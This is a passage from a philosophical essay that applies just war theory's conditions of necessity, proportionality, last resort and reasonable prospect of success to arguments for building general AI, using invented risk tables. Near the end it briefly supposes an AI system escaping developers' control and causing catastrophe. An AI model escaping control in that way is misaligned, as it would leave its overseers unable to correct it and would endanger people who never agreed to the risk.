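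Joanna Mary Firth and Jonathan Quong take an intermediate position. They think an attacker loses one right against harm but keeps another, a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could avoid inflicting with little sacrifice. A defender can therefore wrong the attacker by using unnecessary force. *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm* objects that the distinction between the two rights is spurious. Quong has also explained necessity through a right to rescue. On this account, if a defender could stop an attacker by blowing off one arm but blows off all four limbs, he has failed to rescue three of them when he could have done so without any sacrifice. *Rescue and Necessity* challenges that account with further cases.

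The intermediate position fits the homeowner case better than Frowe's does, and it can explain, without McMahan's comparison of responsibility, why a murderer has a weaker complaint than an innocent person. On all three views, a defender who unnecessarily harms a bystander still wrongs her, because she has not lost any rights and no lesser evil justifies unnecessary harm.

Even if unnecessary harm does some good, that does not make a bystander liable to it. McMahan considers a slightly negligent man who will paralyse a woman unless she stops him. Killing him is certain to work, while a harmless method has a 99.9% chance. Killing him is unnecessary on the trade-off interpretation but not pointless, and McMahan doubts that the man is liable to be killed but grants that he might be. Building general AI at once might likewise do some good that a slower programme would not. But most of the people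 it would endanger are not liable to any harm, so this possible exception would not apply to them.

Compensation is also a poor remedy for bystanders. A company can pay people whom its AI harms in minor ways, but it cannot compensate the dead, and after a catastrophe that killed everyone there would be nobody to pay.

### The four options with a heavier weight on added risk

Suppose each point of risk that AI adds counts double, because it falls on bystanders. The invented figures for the four options then look like this:

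| Option | Risk added by AI, counted double | Other risk removed | Weighted net reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A. No advanced AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Narrow AI | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C. General AI after a delay | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D. General AI now | 12 | 8 | −4 |

Only narrow AI, option B, is now better than having no advanced AI. Option C, which was the best with equal weights, is now worse than B, because the extra risk it adds counts as 5 and it removes only 3 more. Option D is worse than having no advanced AI, by 12 to 8.

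The result doesn't depend on doubling the weight of added risk. C becomes worse than B once a point of added risk counts for more than 1.2 points of removed risk, and D becomes worse than nothing at about 1.33. Narrow AI remains better than nothing at much higher ratios. At the trolley ratio of five to one, its half point of added risk counts as 2.5 against the 3 points it removes. Above six to one, it too is worse than nothing, and only option A is left.

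A ratio based on certain deaths may not apply to small risks spread over billions of people. But a supporter of general AI would need to lower that ratio almost to one, and justify doing so.

### People who also stand to benefit

The most promising reason is that the people AI endangers are also the people it would protect. Philosophers of war have debated a real case of this kind, NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo to protect ethnic Albanians. NATO's pilots flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft fire to reach them, which made their bombing less precise, and NATO killed some of the people it had come to protect. According to *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* (Eggert 2018), NATO killed an estimated 500 civilians in total and lost nobody in the fighting.

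McMahan, in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, argues that civilians whom a war is expected to protect have a somewhat weaker claim not to be harmed as a side effect than civilians with no stake in the war. Suppose a government has imprisoned 100 innocent civilians and will kill 50 of them, chosen at random. Soldiers can rescue them by a method that kills five of the prisoners or by one that kills five neutral civilians. McMahan thinks they should choose the first, because it raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, while the neutral civilians would gain nothing from the rescue.

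He defines an expected beneficiary as someone whose overall risk of harm goes down. Expecting to be richer after the war is not enough, even if the extra wealth would outweigh a tiny risk of death. By this standard, protection from pandemics would make someone an expected beneficiary of AI, but economic growth and answers to the great questions of physics would not.

A harm might carry considerably less weight if the people who suffer it could also expect to benefit. McMahan suggests that a benefit of equal size may be enough to offset a harm when the same people receive both. Elsewhere he is more cautious about risks shared across a group, and thinks a rescuer still wrongs those who would have escaped harm without the rescue, though less seriously than the rescuer would wrong outsiders.

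Applied to the four options, the argument helps C but not D. If everyone is equally exposed to all the risks, D lowers each person's total risk by 2 points compared with doing without advanced AI, so everyone is an expected beneficiary. But compared with narrow AI, D raises each person's risk by half a point, so nobody is. Even if expected benefit reduced the weight to one, D would lose to B and C, as it did in the original table. C lowers everyone's risk by half a point compared with B, so its supporters can argue for equal weights, which would put it back in first place.

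People are not equally exposed to these dangers. Someone who faces half the average danger from other catastrophes would get half the protection but might face the full risk from AI. For her, moving from narrow AI to C adds 2.5 points of risk and removes only 1.5, so she is in the position of a bystander.

In the mortality version, much depends on age and health. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add ten years to each person's life. The expected remaining life of a patient with one year left would rise to 8.8 years, while that of a young woman with 60 years left would fall to 56. She would also gain expected years if AI extended lives by centuries, as Bostrom hopes it might, but she would then be accepting the risk for a much more speculative benefit.

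### Objections to counting expected benefit

Christie (2017), in *Distributing Death in Humanitarian Interventions*, points out that McMahan treats luck differently in other cases. If the wind blows a woman down a well and she is about to crush someone at the bottom, McMahan denies that she is liable, because she is not responsible for her position. An expected beneficiary's position is also a matter of luck, and it is unclear why that luck should weaken a person's protection when the falling woman's does not.

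Eggert accepts that expected benefit matters when the benefit makes up for the harm. If a villain has pushed a man over a cliff, and a rescuer must break either the man's arm or a bystander's arm to save him, she should break the man's, because he will still be much better off. In a second case, one way of saving the man carries a 50% risk of dropping him, and the other carries a 50% risk of dislodging a rock that would kill a bystander below. Eggert thinks the rescuer might as well toss a coin, because no benefit makes up for the harm if the man falls to his death. That is hard to accept, since the man will die without a rescue and even a 50% chance improves his prospects, while the bystander was in no danger.

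Eggert's main reason is that the man had a right not to be pushed, and being spared a wrong is not the sort of benefit that should reduce his protection. If he had tripped instead, Eggert would allow the rescuer to put the risk on him.

This distinction between wrongdoing and misfortune would affect the versions of the claim about AI differently. Heart disease is usually a misfortune, so expected benefit could count in the mortality version. People threatened by a government that means to dominate them with AI are victims of wrongdoing, so on Eggert's view, a rival AI's potential to protect them would not make it easier to justify endangering them. The catastrophe version includes both misfortune (natural pandemics) and wrongdoing (nuclear war).

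Another of Eggert's objections has less force in the case of AI. The objection is that describing Kosovo's civilians as better off as a group conceals that some were bound to die in the course of saving others. One reply is that everyone's chances improved at the time when nobody knew who would die. Eggert answers that this may be a fair way to share a risk within a group but cannot explain why that group should bear it instead of another. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no survivors who gained from it, and no other group could bear the risk. Smaller harms, such as accidents or criminal misuse of AI, would fall unevenly, so the objection applies to them in full.

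### Benefit without consent

Having a good reason to accept a risk is different from accepting it. Christie stresses that the argument from expected benefit depends only on whether it would be rational for people to consent. If they actually consented, they would waive their rights and the argument would not be needed. Eggert doubts that one can presume even that consent would be rational, because people under threat have more reason to want a rescue in which others bear the risk. Nobody can pass the risk of human extinction on to others, but people can prefer a less risky way to get most of the same protection. Their reason to accept general AI is therefore weaker if narrow AI would do nearly as well.

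Some philosophers think people can refuse to be defended, and that a refusal limits what others may do on their behalf. Bowen, in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, requires consent only when the defense endangers the people it is meant to protect. AI would endanger them, so even this narrower requirement applies to it. When people disagree, a majority cannot simply decide for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man beating his five adult children, four of whom refuse help. A neighbour may still use force to protect the fifth.

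The encyclopedia also describes Jonathan Parry's solution, which is not to count the benefits to anyone who refuses. A rescuer may then protect the fifth child, because saving even one child from the beating would justify harming the father. The result is different when a rescue endangers a bystander. Suppose five people are trapped in a lift, and the only way to save them will kill a bystander. If saving five would justify her death but saving four would not, a single refusal makes the rescue impermissible.

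Extending this principle to the four options would mean counting the harm to people who refuse but not their protection. With equal weights and equal exposure, C would be worse than narrow AI if one person in five refused, because its extra protection would fall from 3 points to 2.4, less than its 2.5 points of extra risk. If three in ten refused, D would be worse than no advanced AI, with 6 points of added risk and 5.6 of protection. Narrow AI would remain better than no advanced AI until more than four in five people refused.

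Critics object that this allows a minority to deny protection to a much larger number who want it. Häggström's proposal to seek consent through elections avoids that problem by letting the majority decide. But on Parry's principle, winning an election would not entitle a government to count the benefits to those who voted against.

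## Last resort, proportionality and which benefits count

Just war theorists hold that a government proposing a war must show that no safer option would serve as well, a requirement they call last resort. Anyone who claims that a country needs general AI must show the same thing. Winning an election would not show it, because voters can approve a dangerous project when a safer one would have served them as well.

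The last resort condition can be read in two ways. On the sequential reading, a state may fight only after it has tried every peaceful means and all have failed. On the comparative reading, it may fight only if it cannot reasonably expect any peaceful means to do as well with less harm, so it may skip measures that would plainly fail. The British MP Peter Bradley seems to have had the sequential reading in mind when he spoke in favour of invading Iraq in 2003. Cécile Fabre (2025), in *Ours to question why*, quotes him as saying that diplomacy "must come first" but must also have a limit.

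That limit is hard to locate. The just war theorist Michael Walzer objected that nobody can ever reach the last option, because there is always something else to try, such as another round of talks. Taken literally, the sequential reading rules out every war, including wars against genocide.

### Aloyo's case for dropping last resort

Eamon Aloyo argues in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* (2015) that just war theory would be better without the last resort condition, because most versions of the condition favour non-violence even when non-violence does more harm. In an example from his earlier working paper, *The Last of Last Resort* (2014), a state can achieve a just cause either by a war that kills 50,000 people or by economic sanctions that kill 100,000. Both methods are equally likely to work, and half the dead would be innocent in either case. If the state must try peaceful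 means first, it must impose the sanctions and kill twice as many innocent people.

The example has some basis in history. Aloyo cites research on the UN sanctions against Iraq in the 1990s, which by one disputed estimate killed between 200,000 and 500,000 people. He doesn't conclude that a war would have been better, since both policies could have been wrong.

Aloyo also considers a version of last resort that compares how awful the options are. It gives the right answer about the sanctions, but he thinks proportionality already covers it, because Thomas Hurka's account of proportionality includes a comparison with the alternatives. So Aloyo objects to a standing preference for peaceful means, but he would still require leaders to choose the policy that severely harms the fewest innocent people.

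Two other philosophers define last resort in a way that avoids Aloyo's main objection. Henry Shue (2016), in *Last Resort and Proportionality*, takes it to mean that military action is the "least evil means of resistance". This definition doesn't require sanctions that would kill twice as many people as military action. Suzanne Uniacke (2023), in *In Defence of Necessity*, bases the condition on a general duty to avoid needless harm. She likens its structure to necessity in self-defense, where the defender must first establish whether he needs to use force at all and then how much. Aloyo would say that the name no longer fits, because neither definition requires war to come last. He may be right, but then the three disagree mostly about what to call the comparison between war and its alternatives.

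Some people also defend last resort on practical grounds, as a restraint on politicians. Aloyo replies that he knows of no good evidence that it restrains them. James Pattison (2023), in *In Defence of Jus Ad Bellum Criteria*, accepts that in ideal theory all the conditions for going to war reduce to proportionality, but he thinks that in practice leaders can too easily assert that their war is proportionate. Last resort gives critics a more definite objection, for example that the United States and Britain should have given Hans Blix, the UN's chief weapons inspector, more time in Iraq. Pattison gives no evidence that such criticism restrains leaders either. Still, a leader who has to name the alternatives and explain why each would fail is easier to refute than one who only has to claim that the good outweighs the harm.

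### How necessity relates to proportionality

Lazar argues that a defender who meets the necessity condition almost always meets the proportionality condition too. The necessity test compares an option with less harmful ones, which normally include doing no harm, and the comparison with doing no harm is the proportionality test. But an option can be proportionate without being necessary, as building general AI now was in the table of four options with equal weights.

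Lazar found an exception, which he illustrates with a case called Pressure-1. An attacker is about to break a defender's wrist, and the defender's foot is on a pressure pad. If the defender leaves his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker. If he lifts it, a different dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot meets the necessity condition, because it protects him as well as his only alternative and does less harm. But a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. An act can be necessary and still disproportionate because proportionality is judged against doing no harm, even when the defender cannot avoid doing some.

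In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar considers two responses to Pressure-1. The first gives up proportionality as a condition of justified defense. Lazar prefers the second, which holds that the defender should lift his foot as the lesser of two wrongs, although self-defense does not justify doing so.

In Pressure-2 the defender has a third option. If he presses down harder, a weaker dart will give the attacker a bad headache and probably stop the attack. This is proportionate, and it makes the year in hospital unnecessary as well as disproportionate. Lazar's proof uses the same pairs of numbers as his necessity test. Let the disproportionate option be [h₁, a₁], so that the harm it inflicts exceeds the harm it averts, and let the proportionate one be [h₂, a₂]. Then

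h₁ > a₁ and h₂ ≤ a₂, so h₁ − h₂ > a₁ − a₂.

Compared with a proportionate option, a disproportionate option's extra harm outweighs its extra protection, so it fails the necessity test. Lazar concludes that necessity entails proportionality whenever the defender has at least one proportionate option.

This needs a small correction. His test compares an option only with less harmful ones, so the proof works only if the proportionate option is also the less harmful of the two. Suppose a defender's only choices are [5, 3] and [10, 12]. The first is disproportionate, but it passes the necessity test because nothing less harmful is available. The trade-off interpretation avoids this gap because it selects the option with the greatest net benefit, which here is the second. The gap also doesn't matter when the defender has the option of doing no harm.

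An AI developer can usually avoid doing harm by not building. It may expect others to build something worse, but that would be their doing, so the developer isn't standing on a pressure pad. A company whose unsafe AI system already ran a hospital might be in that position if patients would suffer whether it left the system on or switched it off.

Lazar also explains why it matters which condition an option fails. Inflicting an unnecessary but proportionate harm is at least better than doing nothing. If the harm is also disproportionate, the defender would have done better to suffer the attack. Building general AI now was unnecessary but proportionate when added and removed risk counted equally, and it was both unnecessary and disproportionate when added risk counted double.

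### Whether to merge the two conditions

Since the conditions are so closely connected, some philosophers want to combine them. Uwe Steinhoff defends only three conditions for going to war: just cause, right intention and proportionality. According to Pattison, Steinhoff treats last resort as a label for considerations about the alternatives to war. In *Reply to Critics* (2023), Steinhoff maintains that necessity and proportionality are separate conditions in self-defense but must be merged in just war theory.

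Uniacke argues against merging necessity with proportionality, using an example about children suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car. A passer-by could smash the window with someone else's valuable antique war club. She also has a screwdriver, but it is much less reliable against toughened glass. To decide whether she needs the club, she compares it with the screwdriver, but to decide whether using it would be proportionate, she compares the damage to the club and the car with the plight of the children. Steinhoff describes an insufficiently reliable means as "thus disproportionate", which Uniacke thinks confuses the two comparisons.

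Suppose the passer-by also has a brick that would break the glass just as well. Using the antique club would still be proportionate, because the children matter far more than the club, but it would be unnecessary. If she only wanted to rescue wilting flowers from the car, smashing the window would be disproportionate whichever tool she used.

An act can also be necessary but disproportionate, which is how Uniacke sees the killing in an English case from 1884. Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors, had killed and eaten their cabin boy to keep themselves and another man alive. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, and that the boy, who was already unconscious, would have died well before them. The court still rejected the claim that killing him was the lesser evil.

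Lazar would have to describe the case differently, because on his definition a disproportionate killing is also unnecessary if the killer had the option of doing no harm, as the sailors did. Uniacke uses "necessary" in its everyday sense, to mean that there was no other way to survive. Hurka also uses it in this sense when he says that a war can be the only way to achieve certain goods, and so a last resort, but still be disproportionate. But his comparative test also requires the war to do better on balance than every alternative. A disproportionate war can't pass that test if staying out of the war is one of the alternatives.

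Someone who says that the world needs AI may likewise mean only that nothing else would achieve some goal. Dudley and Stephens could have said the same about their killing. People also use "necessity" to excuse breaking a rule, as Dudley and Stephens did in their plea. In a book review, Shue calls this the "dangerous version" of necessity and contrasts it with necessity as a limit on needless killing.

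Uniacke's argument works better for the brick than for the screwdriver. The brick is just as good as the club, so we can see that the club is unnecessary without weighing anything. But if the club had a 90% chance of breaking the glass in time and the screwdriver 85%, the passer-by would have to decide whether five percentage points of safety for the children were worth a priceless antique. Uniacke accepts that such judgments involve values but regards them as mainly predictions. In this case the probabilities are already known and the choice is entirely about value, which supports Steinhoff.

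A merged condition could therefore give all the right answers if it included a comparison with every alternative, as Pattison says in a footnote. But people might apply only the simpler half of it. The four-line argument for building advanced AI has this problem, because it includes only the comparison between AI's risk and the danger AI removes. The two conditions also call for different responses when they aren't met. A government whose AI programme is unnecessary should switch to a better one, whereas a government whose programme is disproportionate should stop even if it has no better alternative. These seem good enough reasons to keep the conditions separate.

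### Hurka on which benefits count

Both conditions depend on which benefits count, and just war theory doesn't count every good effect. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka imagines a war that would give pleasure to soldiers bored with training, inspire great art or end a recession, and he thinks none of these benefits helps to justify it. The Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, but an economic benefit like that doesn't make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate.

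Benefits that give a state a just cause for war, such as stopping aggression or genocide, clearly count towards proportionality. Hurka adds others that could not justify a war by themselves but count once there is a just cause, such as disarming the aggressor, deterring future aggressors and ending lesser forms of oppression. When Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, the islands had so few inhabitants that recovering them might not have justified a war. Hurka suggests that deterrence may have done more than recovering the islands to make Britain's response proportionate. The original cause must still be serious, or a state could use a trivial wrong as an excuse to disarm its neighbour.

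Economic benefits also count sometimes, depending on how they come about. Suppose Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait in 1990 and driven up the price of oil. Hurka thinks preventing the resulting damage to the world economy would have strengthened the case for war, because it would have followed from ending the occupation, which was the just cause. Growth from arms production follows only from the means of fighting, so it doesn't count.

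He is much less selective about harms than about benefits. Damage to the economy and the loss of great art both count against a war, even though economic growth doesn't count in its favour.

The same limits on which benefits count apply to the alternatives to war. The United States could have spent the money for the 1991 Gulf War on development aid to Africa, perhaps with better results. Hurka denies that this made the war wrong, because aid would not have achieved any of the war's relevant benefits.

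Pattison's approach is more permissive. He imagines a state that goes to war to annex a remote, uninhabited island and, to limit the backlash, gives the other country's people so much money, technology and medicine that far fewer of them die each year. He considers the war proportionate even though it has no just cause. Hurka would not count the gifts toward proportionality. Even if they do count, the state could have sent the medicine without taking the island, so the war was unnecessary.

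### Cures and economic growth from AI

Hurka wrote about war, so applying his limits to AI is an inference. Suppose a government defends general AI as a way to prevent pandemics. New vaccines would count, and so would avoiding a pandemic's economic damage, which resembles the damage from a higher oil price. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would not count, because it would come from the AI system, not from preventing pandemics. Growth from building data centres would be excluded for the same reason as growth from arms production.

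The exclusion can change the result. With equal weights, building general AI after a delay had a net reduction in risk one percentage point greater than building it now. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that point represents 80 million expected deaths. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about as many people die in 470 days. So if general AI ended all such deaths as soon as it arrived, counting cures would favour building it now over any delay longer than that. If added risk counts double, the gap grows to four points, and the delay would have to exceed five years. These assumptions are very generous to AI, and the calculation leaves out future generations, but it shows why AI's supporters want to count cures.

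Hurka's limits on which benefits count suit an activity that needs an aggressor or oppressor to justify it. A lesser-evil justification doesn't need one, which is a good reason to let some other benefits count. Uniacke discusses someone who drives on an expired licence to get a badly injured person to hospital. Even if the injury were purely accidental, it would help to justify the driving, but being late for work would not. Preventing deaths from disease can likewise help to justify a risk. Most economic growth is more like getting to work on time, although growth that lifted people out of severe poverty would be a stronger case.

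Counting cures as a benefit still needs its own justification, because it changes which alternatives are relevant. If a government counts cures for heart disease in favour of general AI, it must also consider other ways to find them, including ordinary medical research and AI built only for medicine. It can't set these aside as irrelevant to pandemics, as Hurka sets aside aid to Africa. No single alternative would provide everything general AI is expected to provide, but a government can fund vaccines, medical research and clean energy together, so it should compare general AI with that combination.

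A benefit also counts in favor of an option only if it depends on choosing that option. If AI built after a delay would cure the same diseases, the case for building it now can include only the lives that would be lost during the delay, and the calculation above includes only those.

### Whether other measures must be tried first

The sequential reading of last resort, which requires trying every alternative first, is as unworkable for AI as it is for war. A government could always negotiate another treaty or develop another vaccine, so under this reading it could never build general AI, however safe the technology became.

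But trying something else first can be worthwhile, and an example from Aloyo's 2014 working paper helps to show when. Aloyo supposes that sanctions have a 51% chance of success and war a 95% chance, and that each would impose the same risks on innocent people. A state that tried sanctions and went to war only if they failed would succeed about 98% of the time, provided the delay did not reduce the war's chance of success. But the expected harm to innocent people would be about one and a half times that of going to war at once, because in 49% of cases they would suffer both policies. Aloyo adds that the enemy might use the time to arm. If the delay cut the later war's chance of success below about 90%, going to war at once would be more likely to succeed than trying sanctions first.

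The case for trying a measure first is strongest when the measure is harmless and waiting does little harm. Improving ventilation to slow the spread of disease would injure hardly anybody, but it is harder to say whether waiting would do little harm, since people may die of other causes in the meantime.

Governments can often pursue safer measures while they decide about AI. A state can develop vaccines and study AI safety in the same year, whereas it can't easily negotiate with a country while invading it. So for most alternatives to AI, the comparative reading is enough, provided the comparison is fair. Demis Hassabis can argue that collective action on climate change will be too slow without waiting for it to fail, but he has to estimate how much it would achieve with serious support and compare that with what AI would add.

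Hurka's account of proportionality suggests a further requirement. He holds that a state can't show its war is proportionate by comparing it with something worse that it would otherwise wrongly do. For example, a war doesn't become proportionate because the country would otherwise fight a more destructive one without just cause. Similarly, a company can't defend a risky AI project by saying it would otherwise build a more reckless one. And if a government has a duty to take cheap precautions against pandemics, it can't neglect them and then credit AI with removing the danger that remains as a result.

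This could make a large difference to the four options. Suppose that such precautions would halve the other dangers without adding any risk, and that each kind of AI would then remove half as much risk as before. With equal weights, building general AI now would add 6 points of risk and remove only 4, so it would be disproportionate. Building it after a delay would add 3 and remove 3, for no net gain. Narrow AI would add 0.5 and remove 1.5, so it would be the only one of the three still worth building.

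## Reasonable prospect of success

A government that goes to war or builds general AI to avert a danger should count only the protection it is likely to achieve. Just war theorists usually make this a separate condition, under which a state may not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes "reasonable" to mean that the chance of success is not very low. International law contains no such rule. Awkwardly, the condition would have counted against Ukraine's resistance to Russia in 2022 if Ukraine's chances had been bad enough. It also seems to favour bullies, because resistance is harder to justify against a stronger aggressor.

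### Three accounts of the condition

Theorists disagree about whether a reasonable prospect of success is a separate condition. Shue, in *Last Resort and Proportionality*, lists it alongside the other two, and requires that military action actually have a reasonable prospect of stopping the evil it resists. Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity*, treats it as part of proportionality, because a war with little chance of achieving its aims does more damage than its expected benefits can justify. Lazar and McMahan treat the chance of success as one factor that defenders weigh when comparing their options. Lazar adds, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on war, that if a war is necessary and proportionate, there is no further question about its prospects, so even very poor odds can be acceptable when fighting is still the best option.

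These accounts can give different answers. Suppose an invader is about to massacre 100,000 people. Armed resistance has a 5% chance of saving them all, but it will kill 1,000 civilians whom the invader does not threaten. If the chance of success must be at least 10%, resistance is ruled out. It may still be proportionate, because it saves 5,000 people on average, or five for each civilian it kills. That is close to the ratio McMahan thinks most people require. But if there is time to evacuate 10,000 people instead, with no risk to anyone, resistance fails the necessity test.

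The threshold seems the least plausible of the three, since it would forbid resistance at a 5% chance of success even if only the invaders could be hurt. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar allows that a threshold might be a useful heuristic. One reason to want one is that people almost always overestimate what military force will achieve, as his encyclopedia article notes. If the true chance in the example were 1%, resistance would kill as many people as it saved. *Just War Theory and Likelihood of Success* (Patterson and Joustra, 2025) argues that theorists who keep the condition must rethink it as part of the whole just war tradition.

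### Probability and completeness

In assessing how effective a defense is, McMahan distinguishes how likely it is to avert harm from how much of the harm it would avert. For example, one defense might have a 99% chance of averting all of a threatened harm, while another is certain to avert 99% of it.

Suppose eight billion people are at risk. A defense with a 99% chance of saving everyone and a 1% chance of saving no one would leave 80 million expected deaths, as would an incomplete defense that is certain to save 99% of people. Anyone who thinks human extinction is worse than the deaths alone has a reason to prefer the incomplete defense, because it leaves nearly everyone alive.

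People who make claims about AI can easily confuse the probability of success with the degree of success. AI may be very likely to help a little against climate change but much less likely to solve the problem. An argument for building AI can't combine the probability of the modest outcome with the benefits of the ambitious one.

### Futile defense

Sometimes an attacker is so much stronger than his victim that she cannot stop him, though she could still punch him or scratch his face. Flanigan (2023) describes a puzzle about such cases in *Futile Resistance as Protest*. Most people think the victim may fight back, but a blow that cannot avert the threat is not effective, so it cannot be necessary either, and it looks like gratuitous harm.

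The philosopher Daniel Statman gave the most influential answer in 2008. One of his cases is the Warsaw ghetto uprising of April 1943, in which Jews facing deportation to the Treblinka death camp took up arms, knowing they would almost certainly die. In passages quoted in *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth 2022), Statman argues that they were fighting for their honour. An aggressor treats his victims as mere objects, and by resisting they show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are not. Statman thinks such resistance always succeeds, because the act of resisting reaffirms the victims' honour. The fighters therefore met the success condition, although they could not save their lives.

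Hereth objects that this answer faces a dilemma. If the victims would have lost their honour by not fighting, then people who do not resist rape or murder are dishonoured, which is false and insulting. If the victims would have kept their honour without fighting, they did not need to harm anyone to protect it. Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability* (2016), similarly asks why a victim who wants to affirm her honour must do so by hurting someone. Øverland, in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain* (2011), thinks that a person's attitude to what she faces saves her honour, and that a few futile shots add nothing.

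Honour is also hard to reconcile with proportionality. A grave insult does not justify breaking someone's arm, so a threat to honour seems too slight to justify the violence that victims may use. According to Flanigan, Statman's solution is to measure proportionality by the physical attack whenever the victim cannot stop it, which he admits is odd. Helen Frowe, who prefers to speak of moral standing, holds that the affront is itself serious and makes the attack more serious. Flanigan replies that this would change the rules for ordinary defense too, because adding the affront might justify killing an attacker whose assault was not quite serious enough on its own.

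Flanigan holds that futile resistance is protest, not defense. Protest is justified when it fits the wrong, meaning it must be proportionate, aimed at whoever is responsible, and strong enough to express the victim's rejection. Saying "no" may be too little, just as saying "thank you" may be too little for a great kindness. This view avoids Hereth's dilemma, because a victim who chooses not to protest does not lose her honour. It has more trouble with cases where peaceful protest would be no worse for the victim than violence. Flanigan suggests that peaceful protest is then gracious rather than fitting. But if it would spare someone a broken wrist, it is hard to see why violent protest isn't gratuitous.

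Other philosophers explain futile defense by appealing to justice between attacker and victim. In *Against Moral Taint* (2021), Statman argues that their view has unacceptable results, and that honour is still the best candidate for what the victim is protecting.

### Liability to pointless harm

In McMahan's case Shock, futile resistance has none of the benefits it might otherwise have. A murderer is diverting a trolley towards a trapped woman, and he must hold down a lever for several minutes to do so. She can send one electric current along the track, which will give him a brief but intensely painful shock. He has strapped himself to the lever, so the shock will not make him release it, and she will die anyway. McMahan stipulates that nobody can deserve to suffer, that the shock would deter no one, and that sending it would demean her dignity instead of affirming it. The question is whether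 the murderer is still liable to be shocked.

McMahan thinks people cannot be liable to pointless harm, because on his view they are liable only to harm that someone has to bear, and nobody has to bear the pain of the shock. He also argues that if people could be liable to pointless harm, there would be no way to tell how much was proportionate, because such harm averts nothing. The shock is minor compared with the murder, but that comparison is how people judge whether a punishment is deserved, and McMahan wants to keep liability separate from desert.

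Many readers will still feel that she may send the current. McMahan suspects that they cannot really set aside the thought that the murderer deserves it or that sending it would affirm her dignity. He may be right, but then intuitions about the case are weak evidence for or against his view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard externalists hold, contrary to Frowe, that the poisoner whose victim is past saving is liable to harm. They would presumably say the same about the murderer, and so disagree with McMahan on principle.

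### When bystanders bear the harm

None of these views would justify a futile act that harms a bystander. Suppose the woman on the track could send the current only through a passer-by. He has not insulted her honour, and hurting him to make a point would treat him as an object too. Nor would hurting him be fitting protest, since he is not responsible for the attack. Standard externalists could not call him liable, because he has done nothing. A lesser-evil justification would also fail, because the act prevents no harm.

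Øverland thinks victims are permitted to fight back even when they will fail, mainly because a culpable attacker has a weaker claim to protection. Wars normally kill people who are innocent or not very culpable, so he concludes that success matters more in war than in private self-defense.

Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, also distinguishes war from personal self-defense, which she thinks can be justified even when it will probably fail. She bases the success condition for war on political authority and responsibility. Her distinction doesn't fully solve the puzzle of futile defense, since defense that will probably fail still has some chance of success, while futile defense has none. But it helps explain why governments need better odds than individuals do. Lang points out that soldiers fight under orders, so their commanders should not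 waste their lives, and that a hopeless war may kill many of the civilians it was meant to protect.

AI developers are more like the government than the lone victim, because they risk the lives of people who did not choose the project and have not attacked anyone. In the catastrophe and mortality versions of their argument, there is often no attacker to protest against. Someone with heart disease, for example, cannot defend his honour against it by endangering his neighbours. Aaronson's wish to see whether AI could help with the crises of civilization might justify a harmless experiment, but not one that could kill bystanders.

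### From building AI to reducing a danger

Applying the success condition to AI is again an inference. Suppose a government wants general AI in order to reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic. Three things have to happen:

1. Developers build the system and keep it under control.
2. People use it against pandemics.
3. Using it makes a catastrophic pandemic less likely than it would have been anyway.

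Suppose, purely for illustration, that these steps have chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The chance that all three succeed is then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

Each figure must be the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. Here, 0.5 is the chance that people use the system against pandemics if it exists and is under control, and 0.4 is the chance that it makes a difference if they do use it. If someone estimated the last step without this assumption, the cases in which nobody built or used the system would already lower their estimate, and multiplying would count those failures twice.

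Those who favour a threshold would have to decide whether a 0.18 chance of success counts as very low. On the other accounts, whether it is a reasonable prospect depends on the harm and the alternatives. For example, a vaccine project with an 18% chance of preventing a catastrophic pandemic, and no serious risks, would be well worth funding.

General AI is different because of the risk it adds. In the earlier table with equal weights, building it now added 6 percentage points of risk and removed 8. Suppose it would remove those 8 points only if all three steps succeeded, and would otherwise remove nothing. With a 0.18 chance of that, the expected reduction would be 1.44 points, far less than the 6 points added. To break even, the three steps together would need a 75% chance of success, or about 91% each if they were equally likely.

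The protection also depends on more conditions than the harm does, because an AI system that escaped control could cause a catastrophe even if no one ever used it against pandemics.

The claim that AI "could" reduce the risk of pandemics is true whether the chance is 0.18 or 0.0018. Lazar rejected definitions of necessity that rely on "could" for a similar reason. The word also does not specify how much of the risk AI would remove. Someone who says only that AI could help has therefore not shown that it meets the success condition on any of the three accounts. Likewise, critics who say only that AI could kill everyone have not shown how large that risk is.

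Each step needs its own evidence. Developers could support the claim that they can build and control the system by showing how similar systems have behaved in tests and in ordinary use, and whether people managed to correct them or shut them down. This evidence is weaker if the planned system would be much more capable than the ones they tested. A company's hopes are weak evidence that anyone would use the system against pandemics. A funded programme would be stronger evidence, especially if a public health agency had the staff and legal authority to run it and a guaranteed share of the system's computing time.

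Hurka measures a war's effects against what would have happened without it. If a war to remove a dictator kills 10,000 civilians, but he would have killed 100,000, the war saves 90,000 on balance. To show that AI would reduce the risk of a pandemic, a government would likewise have to compare the risk with AI to the risk with only the vaccines and research it would have had anyway. It could test whether research groups with AI design vaccines faster than groups without it. But faster design would save few lives if most of the delay came from factories or regulators.

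Demis Hassabis looks to technology because he expects collective action on climate change to be too slow, but replacing power stations with whatever AI designed might also require collective action. It would not if the new technology were so cheap that people adopted it for their own benefit. Evidence about its likely cost would therefore be more useful here than further evidence of AI's abilities.

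In the rival-AI version, the developer's work may speed up its rivals, so the developer needs evidence that its system would reduce the danger rival AI poses to people by more than its work increases that danger.

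## How much must be given up for a less harmful option

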